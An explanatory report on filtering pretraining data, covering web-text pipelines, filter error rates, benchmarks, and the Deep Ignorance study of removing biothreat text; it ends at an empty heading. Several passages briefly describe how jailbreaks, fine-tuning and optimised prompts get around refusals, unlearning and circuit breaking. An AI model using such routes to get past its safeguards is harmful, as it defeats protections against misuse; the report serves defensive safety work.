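# Training-data filtering tools for frontier AI labs: what they would need to do and how their effects can be measured

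## What a training-data filter is and why developers use one

A training-data filter removes, masks or replaces parts of the text used to train a language model. A language model is a program that acquires its abilities by predicting the next token (a word or word piece) across an enormous collection of text, so the choice of text strongly affects which facts and skills it can learn. Most filters score whole documents, such as web pages or articles, and the developer drops those that score too high. Developers have long used such filters to remove spam and duplicate pages. More recently, some have also used them to remove text on selected subjects, such as biological weapons or computer intrusion. The subject they want to keep out of the model is called the forget domain, and the knowledge they want to leave intact is called the retain domain.

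### From collection to finished model

The training data for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, can be traced in unusual detail because the developers published the data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering by simple rules about web address, length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the starting number. The team then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality, and added academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles.

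Pretraining, the first long run on broad text, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of this material. For mid-training, the team selected 100 billion tokens to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. It then trained the models on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents. In post-training, the last stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, train it to favour better answers over worse ones, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total.

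The boundaries between these stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised text. Other researchers call it annealing, and *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts the training on long documents as part of it.

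Microsoft AI (2026) attributes the broad knowledge of its model MAI-Thinking-1 to pretraining and mid-training, and its way of reasoning and responding to later reinforcement learning. A filter meant to keep knowledge out of a model therefore has to act early, because facts learned in pretraining are still there when post-training begins. It also has to cover the later stages. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found material on hacking in both the mid-training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and removed it from both, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. In reinforcement learning, the material to remove may be an exercise and its scoring program, which a filter built for web pages would miss.

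### Three purposes

Developers do most filtering to improve the training text. Olmo 3's rules and duplicate checks serve this purpose, as does its quality classifier, a small program that Ettinger and colleagues trained to tell selected question-and-answer text and chat conversations from ordinary web pages. "Quality" here means resemblance to examples the developers liked. They judge the result by whether models trained on the text score higher, and a junk page that slips through does almost no harm.

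Developers also filter to keep out illegal or private material. Web collections contain abusive content, for example, and the Olmo team used a blocklist of addresses to drop adult sites and spam. Private information proved harder to define. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper was written for the public. Ettinger and colleagues therefore considered whether a document was of a type that people intend to publish. One language model checked the first page of each PDF for sensitive details, a smaller one identified the type of document from the first 5,000 characters, and a set of rules combined the results. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs that remained at that point and left 148 million. Missing even one bank statement can matter to the person it belongs to, regardless of how the finished model scores on tests.

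Developers usually filter data to make a model better, but when they filter against dangerous knowledge or unwanted behaviour, they want it to do worse at something. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that bears on biological threats. Such text may be accurate, legal and well written, so a quality filter would tend to keep it. Much of it is also dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker, and Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question how cleanly a filter can separate harmful content from beneficial content. Developers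 filtering against unwanted behaviour might remove abuse or accounts of AI systems deceiving people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, than for general tendencies such as toxicity.

### Filtering beside other safeguards

A developer worried about dangerous knowledge can also leave the training text unfiltered and intervene later, usually through refusal training, in which post-training examples teach the model to decline harmful requests. But the knowledge stays in the model, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users can get around the refusals with specially constructed prompts, called jailbreaks.

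Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge after training. Li and colleagues built a method that disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping it steady on harmless text. In one model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. But when the team applied unlearning to a similar model and then trained it further on cybersecurity text, its lost performance in that subject came back. Further training on a narrower set of text is called fine-tuning, and O'Brien and colleagues report that it can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps or fewer.

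Developers can monitor a deployed model by using separate classifiers to screen requests and answers, and can block an exchange or cut off a user. People with a legitimate need for the model's knowledge can still get it, and the developer can improve the monitor when someone discovers a new attack. However, monitoring works only if the developer runs the model.

Filtering appeals to developers because jailbreaks and brief fine-tuning can recover little from a model that never learned the material. But the developer must decide what to remove before the most expensive part of the work, and correcting a bad decision may mean training again from scratch. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions on the missing subject when the relevant passage was in the prompt, as it might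 be after a web search. Few people therefore propose filtering as a substitute for other safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it alongside refusal training, continuous monitoring and phased access, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that hold its parameters, anyone can copy the model, run it on private machines and fine-tune it. The developer's monitor does not run on those machines, a modest amount of further training can remove the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. Moonshot AI, which plans to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, 2026, told reporters that it did not want an open release to advance the frontier of hacking ability, according to The Indian Express'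 *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

The case for filtering is weaker for a closed model, which users reach only through the developer's servers, because monitoring can prevent much of the same misuse while hindering legitimate users less. O'Brien and colleagues still see a use for filtering closed models, because monitors are unlikely to stop every attack, and one that gets through does less damage if the model lacks the knowledge the attacker wants.

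### How a filter makes mistakes

A classifier gives each document a score, and the threshold is the score above which the developer removes it. Chen and colleagues, for instance, chose a threshold of 0.939 for their main result. Wherever the threshold lies, the filter will miss some unwanted documents and remove some harmless ones. Two measures describe these errors:

- Precision is the share of the removed documents that deserved removal.
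- Recall is the share of the unwanted documents that the filter caught.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

When unwanted documents have a low base rate, meaning they are rare in the collection, even an accurate classifier can remove mostly harmless ones. Suppose that a collection holds one million documents and that 1 in 1,000 is unwanted, which makes 1,000 unwanted documents and 999,000 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 95% of the unwanted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones removes 950 unwanted documents and 9,990 harmless ones, or 10,940 in all. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are unwanted, is 950 ÷ 10,940, or 8.7%, so about 91% of what the filter removes is harmless.

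By the same arithmetic, a classifier's F1 score depends on the share of documents that are unwanted, so a score from one collection may not apply to another. In the million documents above, F1 is about 0.16. On a collection in which half the documents are unwanted, the same classifier would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated artificial ones, on which their two best classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94. Such scores help in comparing classifiers, but they do not measure how much harmless text a filter will remove from web data.

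Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more unwanted documents but also remove more harmless ones. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates for the same million documents.

| Threshold | Unwanted documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (lenient) | 300 | 999 | 41% | 70% | 0.52 |
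| Middle | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 95% | 0.16 |
| Low (strict) | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 99% | 0.04 |

The strict filter catches 40 more unwanted documents than the one in the middle row, but it also removes 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each extra unwanted document caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the subject. The lenient filter has the best F1 score but leaves 300 unwanted documents in place, and if they concern weapons, they might be enough to teach the model what the developer hoped to keep from it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much for this reason.

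Losing 5% of a collection matters more when the harmless documents removed come disproportionately from certain subjects, as they usually do. A classifier confuses unwanted text with text that resembles it, so a filter for biological weapons is more likely to remove ordinary microbiology than text on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did the most harm in chemistry and biology.

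### Two recurring tests

Researchers have to test the model to find out how filtering affected it, because document counts only describe the filter. For these tests, researchers in this field often use the same two sets of multiple-choice questions.

Researchers who study filters use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of general knowledge, to look for damage to the retain domain. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the test, which has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. One question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the choices are 75, 76 (correct), 22 and 23. Guessing yields 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%. Olmo 3.1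 Think, with 32 billion parameters, now scores 86.4%.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) stands in for the forget domain. Li and colleagues report that the published version contains 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security; an earlier version had 4,157. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing hazardous questions would have helped attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is close to it or is a component of it. A harmless example is the question of which viral vector (a modified virus that carries genes into cells in gene therapy) transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

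Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. They draw a weaker conclusion from a high score, because a model that does well may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. Even a low score should be interpreted with some care, because the test has known flaws. For example, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right.

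Researchers hope to see a model's WMDP score fall towards 25%, the level expected from guessing, while its MMLU score stays the same. But average scores can hide large losses in particular subjects, as the unlearning experiment by Li and colleagues shows. Their 7-billion-parameter model lost 36 points on the biosecurity questions and just 1.5 points on MMLU as a whole, from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, the college biology score barely changed, but computer security fell from 63% to 50% and virology from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below guessing. Some of the loss in virology was presumably welcome, because the subject overlaps with what the team wanted to remove, but it also made the model less useful to virology students. Evaluating a filter likewise requires measuring both the knowledge it was meant to remove and the useful knowledge lost with it.

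## How general web-text pipelines such as FineWeb and DataComp-LM are built and tested

A developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model normally adds a filter to an existing pipeline for cleaning web text. Most developers of leading models keep these pipelines secret, but two groups described theirs in detail in 2024. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains how a team at Hugging Face turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into 15 trillion tokens of English text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a competition in data selection. It provides 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and a fixed training procedure, so that differences between competitors' models should come from the text rather than the training.

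### From web pages to usable text

Penedo and colleagues first used a blocklist of web addresses to drop adult sites. They then used a program called trafilatura to extract the main text from the HTML of each remaining page, because the plain-text version that Common Crawl supplies contains a lot of menus and other boilerplate.

This step has a large effect. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on text from three extractors and compared their core scores, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result. The models scored 20.7 with the ready-made text, 24.5 with trafilatura and 24.1 with resiliparse. The team chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

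Penedo and colleagues used a small classifier to estimate how likely each page was to be in English, and kept pages that scored at least 0.65. They also applied rules from an earlier dataset that check features such as word count, the presence of common words and repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

The team then tried the rules behind C4, an older and smaller dataset that still produced better results on some tests. The rule that deletes every line not ending in a punctuation mark gave the biggest improvement of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The other rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed about 7%, so the team adopted only those.

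One of the adopted rules drops any page that contains a curly bracket. Many programming languages use curly brackets, so the rule removes pages with code. Penedo and colleagues warn that code is probably scarce in FineWeb and advise users to add it from elsewhere. They chose the rule for its effect on HellaSwag, which does not test programming.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

The web is full of copies, such as mirrored sites, reposted articles and pages made from the same template. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies are harder, because comparing every document with every other one would take far too long. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that reduces each document to a short list of numbers:

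1. Split the document into overlapping runs of five words.
2. Apply a hash function, which turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. Keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions, to get 112 numbers for each document.
4. Divide the numbers into 14 groups of eight. If two documents have the same eight numbers in any group, treat them as duplicates.

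The method works because the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, *s*, the share of their distinct five-word runs that appear in both. All eight numbers in a group therefore match with probability *s*⁸, and at least one of the 14 groups matches with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That probability is about 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 56% for 0.7, 77% for 0.75 and 98.8% for 0.85.

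More hash functions would make the cut-off sharper. RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, used 9,000 of them in 450 groups of 20, which by the same formula catches only about 30% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7. FineWeb used fewer to save computing time and storage, at the expense of a less sharp cut-off.

The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, working from newest to oldest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on text with no duplicates removed. To find out why, the team trained one model on the text that survived from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text deleted from it, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists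 and badly formatted pages, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots.

The team then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them performed as well as those trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with only a few copies can do harm.

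The failed attempt gave the team a bad version of the 2013 snapshot to compare with a good one. They calculated more than 50 statistics for both versions and derived 16 possible rules from those that differed most. After testing these on small models, they kept three. One removes documents in which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, which discards about 10% of tokens, compared with 30% for the C4 rule. Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. Before release, the team also masked email addresses and public IP addresses.

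### Teaching a small classifier to recognise quality

Rules can detect broken pages but can't distinguish good explanations from bland ones. A large language model can, but running one over trillions of tokens would be very expensive. To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues therefore used a large model to label a sample of pages and trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels.

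The FineWeb team used Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Pages earned points one at a time, for example for covering basic information or for being suitable for a school curriculum. The team also instructed the model to focus on primary and middle school level, because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages. They then trained a simple regression model to predict the ratings from a numerical summary of each page, using 410,000 ratings for training and the other 50,000 for testing. Scoring all of FineWeb with this regression model took 6,000 hours on an H100, a graphics processor for AI.

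The team kept pages with a score of at least 3. At that threshold the classifier had an F1 score of 82%. The team counted Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so the F1 score measures how well the classifier matches Llama. If Llama misjudges a certain kind of page, the classifier will probably learn the same mistake.

About 1.3 trillion tokens remained, less than 9% of FineWeb. To test this subset, FineWeb-Edu, the team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each from either FineWeb-Edu or FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu models scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the FineWeb models, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46%.

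Li and colleagues also trained a small classifier, but without ratings from a large model. They used fastText, a fast text-classification tool, and trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. They tried several kinds of good text, and the choice made a big difference to models with 6.9 billion parameters. The core score was 35.7 with Wikipedia articles and 41.0 with a mixture of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

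DataComp-LM also tested more elaborate filters using models with 1.4 billion parameters. Rules and deduplication alone gave a core score of 27.5. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful raised it to 28.6, while the fastText classifier, which needs much less compute, reached 30.2. The team also found that people's quality ratings had limited value for identifying good training text. The experiments suggest that developers should spend more effort on choosing the classifier's training examples than on making the classifier more sophisticated.

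The finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues compared it with FineWeb-Edu by training models with about 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens of each. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. To check whether DCLM-Baseline did well because it contained the test questions, they removed the MMLU passages they could find and retrained a model. The score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

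Both classifiers favour some subjects and styles over others. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of text about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. They also found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic papers better than models trained on FineWeb (perplexity of 10.2 versus 12.2, where lower is better), but predicted Reddit posts worse (29.9 versus 23.8). For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues report weaker results on code and mathematics, which they had not made a priority.

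### Small models as a test of large datasets

The FineWeb and DataComp-LM teams trained many small models that differed only in their data, a method known as data ablation, because nobody can train a full-sized model for every possible rule or threshold.

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens to compare filters, and on 350 billion for some tests of deduplication. For each version of the data, they trained two models with different random samples and starting values, then averaged the scores. In total they trained more than 70 models, which took about 80,000 H100 hours. They chose tests on which scores were similar across repeated runs, rose steadily during training and were better than guessing even for small models. The last requirement is hard to meet when testing a filter that removes specialist knowledge, because a small model may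 know too little about the subject for the removal to affect its score.

The method assumes that the dataset that is best for a small model is also best for a large one. Li and colleagues tested this with ten ways of selecting data. They trained models of several sizes on each resulting dataset and calculated the correlation between the smaller models' results and those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

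| Model parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours per model | Correlation with the 6.9-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.838 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.982 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | – |

The smallest model costs less than 1% as much as the largest, so this is a good result. It is less reassuring for a developer choosing between two similar filters, because a correlation across ten methods can be high if small models separate the good methods from the bad ones, even if they often misrank two close competitors. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between identical runs.

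*DataDecide* (2025) tested the assumption on a wider range of data by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets of up to 100 billion tokens each. It measured how often the dataset that was better for the smaller models was also better for the largest ones. Predicting results on MMLU and ARC took much less computing than predicting results on HellaSwag, and some tests, such as one on social situations, were hard to predict at any size. However, the largest models in the study were small. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, about 15 times as many as the largest model in the table above.

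Some effects don't show up in small runs. Penedo and colleagues simulated a dataset of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appeared 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document was unique. In a sample of 1 trillion tokens, most documents were repeated, many of them up to eight times. A developer who tested deduplication only on small samples might conclude that it was unnecessary.

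### How strict should a quality filter be?

A strict filter raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so a long training run has to repeat the same documents many times. The model usually learns less from each repetition than from the one before, and at some point it would learn more from new text of lower quality. The best filtering threshold therefore depends on how long the developer plans to train.

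Li and colleagues found that stricter filtering produced better models. Their models with 6.9 billion parameters had a core score of 41.0 when the classifier kept the top 10% of documents, 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. But these runs were too short to show much about how much repeating text harms a model. At each size, the competition provides about 57 times as much raw text as the model will train on, and the full pipeline keeps about 1.6% of it, so even the strictest of the three filters would have left roughly enough for one pass. The same limitation applies to Penedo and colleagues' comparison of thresholds for FineWeb-Edu, which used runs of 28 billion tokens, a tiny part of the 1.3 trillion available.

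Developers of large models do face that problem. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K3, on 15.5 trillion tokens and described high-quality human text as increasingly limited, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). To train on that many tokens from a single dataset, a developer would have to go through DCLM-Baseline about four times or FineWeb-Edu about 12 times.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) criticised earlier filters for setting the threshold without considering how much computing the training would use. It studied web data for models that learn from images and captions. Its method divides the data into pools of different quality, estimates how useful each pool is for training, and combines these estimates to predict how accurate a model trained on a mixture would be. A developer can then decide which pools to include for a given amount of computing.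 The same reasoning should hold for text, although the developer would have to make new estimates.

Another response is to increase the supply of text. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia built *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a dataset for long training runs, by keeping more of Common Crawl and using language models to rephrase some of it. Rephrasing gives a model new wording to learn from instead of exact repetition, but it adds no new facts, and the rephrasing model can introduce errors. A developer who wants to exclude a subject also has to check the rephrased text, because it did not exist when earlier filters ran.

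Other developers now build on Nvidia's data. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens come from Nvidia's public Nemotron collection, which includes later versions of Nemotron-CC. Motif 3's developers filtered parts of the collection further. Anything Nvidia missed or wrongly removed may therefore affect other companies' models, unless those companies check the data again.

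For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a method they call quality-aware upsampling, which sorts documents into groups by quality and repeats the better groups more often. An excellent page can appear several times in the training data and an average page once, whereas a flat filter treats every page above its threshold the same. The team compared the two methods on models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and upsampling gave better results at every level of repetition they tried.

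They also separated quality from subject matter by first setting how much of the training text should come from each topic, then using upsampling to favour certain documents within a source. This limits the kind of shift that Penedo and colleagues saw in FineWeb-Edu, where a preference for educational writing also changed the mix of topics. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order, in which the developers apply rules, classifiers and deduplication, then adjust the mixture and repeat selected text, and finally score documents by difficulty. The model was trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens.

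It is still hard to tell how much such work contributes to the strongest open models. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) reports that the model makes about 2.5 times better use of added scale than Kimi K2. The company attributes the gain to several architectural changes and "refined training and data recipes", so the figure does not isolate the effect of better data.

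## The Deep Ignorance study of a two-stage filter for biothreat text

The filters in DataComp-LM select web pages by quality, regardless of subject. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues took a deduplicated version of that dataset, added a filter for text related to biological threats, and trained language models from scratch with and without the filter. They released 18 models and their code so that other researchers can check the filter's effects, but withheld the removed text as a precaution.

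The team first got examples of unwanted text from the developers of WMDP, who distribute 24,453 scientific papers related to their biosecurity questions and 66,360 papers on general biology. The filter was meant to remove text like the first group and keep text like the second. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did not address where legitimate biology ends and dangerous knowledge begins, which a developer with a real product would also have to decide.

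### From keywords to a classifier

The first stage is a list of keywords. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model went through the unwanted papers and extracted technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. The study's main text gives the number of papers as 24,453, while an appendix gives 15,231, the number reserved for training the filter. The model then checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in unwanted papers. The final list has 6,178 terms and covers a good deal of ordinary medicine, with entries such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly".

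A program then searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them passed without further checks. These made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the mid-training documents. The search is a simple text lookup that runs on ordinary processors, so it removes most of the classifier's workload with little computation.

The keyword list misses very little but flags far too much. On a test set of scientific papers, its recall was 98% and its precision 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the team added web pages to the test set, and it is probably much lower on the web as a whole. To get labelled web pages, the team had Llama judge about 75,000 pages that the list had flagged. According to the published counts, Llama found unwanted knowledge in only 11% of them, even though the team had told it to count borderline cases as unwanted. If the sample is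 typical, about 89% of the flagged web pages were harmless.

The second stage is a classifier that examines the flagged documents. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text, on 198,184 labelled documents, of which 67,517 were unwanted. On the web, the facts in scientific papers also appear in lectures, news articles and exam questions, so papers alone would have been poor training material. The team had a Llama model rewrite each unwanted paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and added the web pages that Llama had labelled. The team kept all versions of a paper in the same data split so that it never tested the classifier on a rewritten version of a paper used in training.

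ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so it scores longer documents in pieces. The filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold of 0.0105, which is an estimated chance of just over 1% that the piece is unwanted.

### The strong and weak filters

The main experiment compares two filters. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document that contains at least two listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses both stages in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The team also trained models on data filtered with both stages throughout.

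The filter removes a lot of science, and a model might do worse simply because it trained on less of it. For the weak filter, the team therefore added replacement documents in mid-training that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved. The team made up for the rest of the missing text by repeating some documents when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

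The models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an older EleutherAI model. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, half new web text and half mostly academic papers, Wikipedia articles, and instructions with answers. The team included an unusually large amount of science because a filter's effect can be measured only if the unfiltered model learns the subject. Their training differed only in the data, so these are paired runs.

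O'Brien and colleagues published a few random examples of what the weak filter removed in mid-training. Most of the removed documents were academic papers, commonly on biomedicine, public health and virology. But the examples also include an article about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, a Wikipedia page about a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a set of French translations. Mentions of the pandemic explain many of the mistakes. The classifier may have misclassified the French text because it was trained only on English. The team did not measure precision or recall on the actual training data, which would have required labelling many documents, but they think both filters removed a lot of harmless text.

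### Repairing the WMDP-Bio test

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, has 1,273 questions. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so a model can do well without knowing much biology. To find the questions with such shortcuts, the team showed three larger models the four answer options without the question. The models still scored between 50% and 55%. The team removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly, leaving a "robust" set of 868.

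The shortcuts make a filter look less effective than it is. On the 405 removed questions, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the model with the strong filter scored 49%, almost twice the score expected from guessing. A researcher using the original test would have taken many of these correct answers as evidence of knowledge that the filter had failed to remove.

The team also created a cloze version of the test, which never shows the model the four answer options together. Researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for the answer's length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. This makes guessing from the wording harder because the model can't compare the options. The team removed 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

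Another possible flaw was that the filter might have removed practice questions as well as biology, in which case the filtered models would do worse because the format was unfamiliar. To check, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the model with the weak filter on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model improved from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so a lack of practice does not explain it.

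### Effects on biothreat knowledge and other subjects

The table shows results from the description EleutherAI published with its unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. On both versions of WMDP-Bio, guessing gives 25%, and a lower score means the filter worked better. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

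| Model | WMDP-Bio robust | WMDP-Bio cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| Both stages throughout, threshold 0.5 | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% |

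On the cloze test, the first three filters lowered the score to about the level of guessing. They had less effect on the robust questions, where the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above it. Some of those 9 or 10 points probably reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, since removing the 405 most obvious questions is unlikely to have removed every clue. The filtered models may also have learned some of the biology from documents that the filters missed.

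The last row suggests that most of the text the strong filter removed could have been kept. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of the strong filter's share, and 2.02% of the mid-training documents. It still achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction on the cloze test and 65% of its reduction on the robust questions. A developer who can't accept the remaining knowledge would still choose a stricter filter, but a better classifier might get the same result with far fewer mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues regard this as an ordinary engineering problem.

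Filtering did little damage to scores on the general tests. The largest loss on MMLU was 1.7 points, with the strong filter. Differences this small may be due to chance, because each row describes a single model. The weak filter appears to have improved the LAMBADA score by 7 points, but much of that gain may be noise, because another table in the study puts the same unfiltered model at 51.9% instead of 47.1%. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text had so little effect, and concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

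That conclusion is less secure for biology itself. The team scored high-school and college biology separately from the rest of MMLU, and left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. It charts the biology scores without giving exact values, and claims no apparent damage only for subjects other than biology. The overall MMLU score could hide a large loss in biology, because only four of the 57 subjects are closely related to what the filter removed. If each subject counted equally and the strong filter's entire 1.7-point loss fell on those four, they would lose about 24 points each. Nothing suggests that the loss was that concentrated, but a developer who wanted to sell a model to hospitals or biology departments would need to test those subjects in more detail.

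### Circuit breaking as a comparison

Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that developers apply to a model that has already been trained. They add small sets of trainable parameters to several layers, then train these to disrupt the model's processing of the unwanted subject. The training changes the model's internal activity on harmful text so that it no longer resembles the original, while keeping it the same on harmless text. A second version also used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training to imitate an attacker.

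Before any attack, circuit breaking worked at least as well as filtering. Applied to the unfiltered model, it reduced the score on the robust questions to 29.5%, or 27.4% with latent adversarial training. The cloze scores were 29.1% and 24.4%, respectively. The basic version weakened some other capabilities, including a loss of 5 points on HellaSwag, but latent adversarial training reduced that loss to less than 1 point. Circuit breaking needs no new pretraining run, so a developer who controls access to the model might reasonably prefer it.

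Filtering and circuit breaking also have different weaknesses when attackers can change only the prompt. Circuit breaking was more resistant to prompts containing 16 solved questions, while filtering was more resistant on average to prompts that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers. Combining the methods made the models more resistant to the solved questions and to attacks on their internal activity.

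### Resistance to fine-tuning

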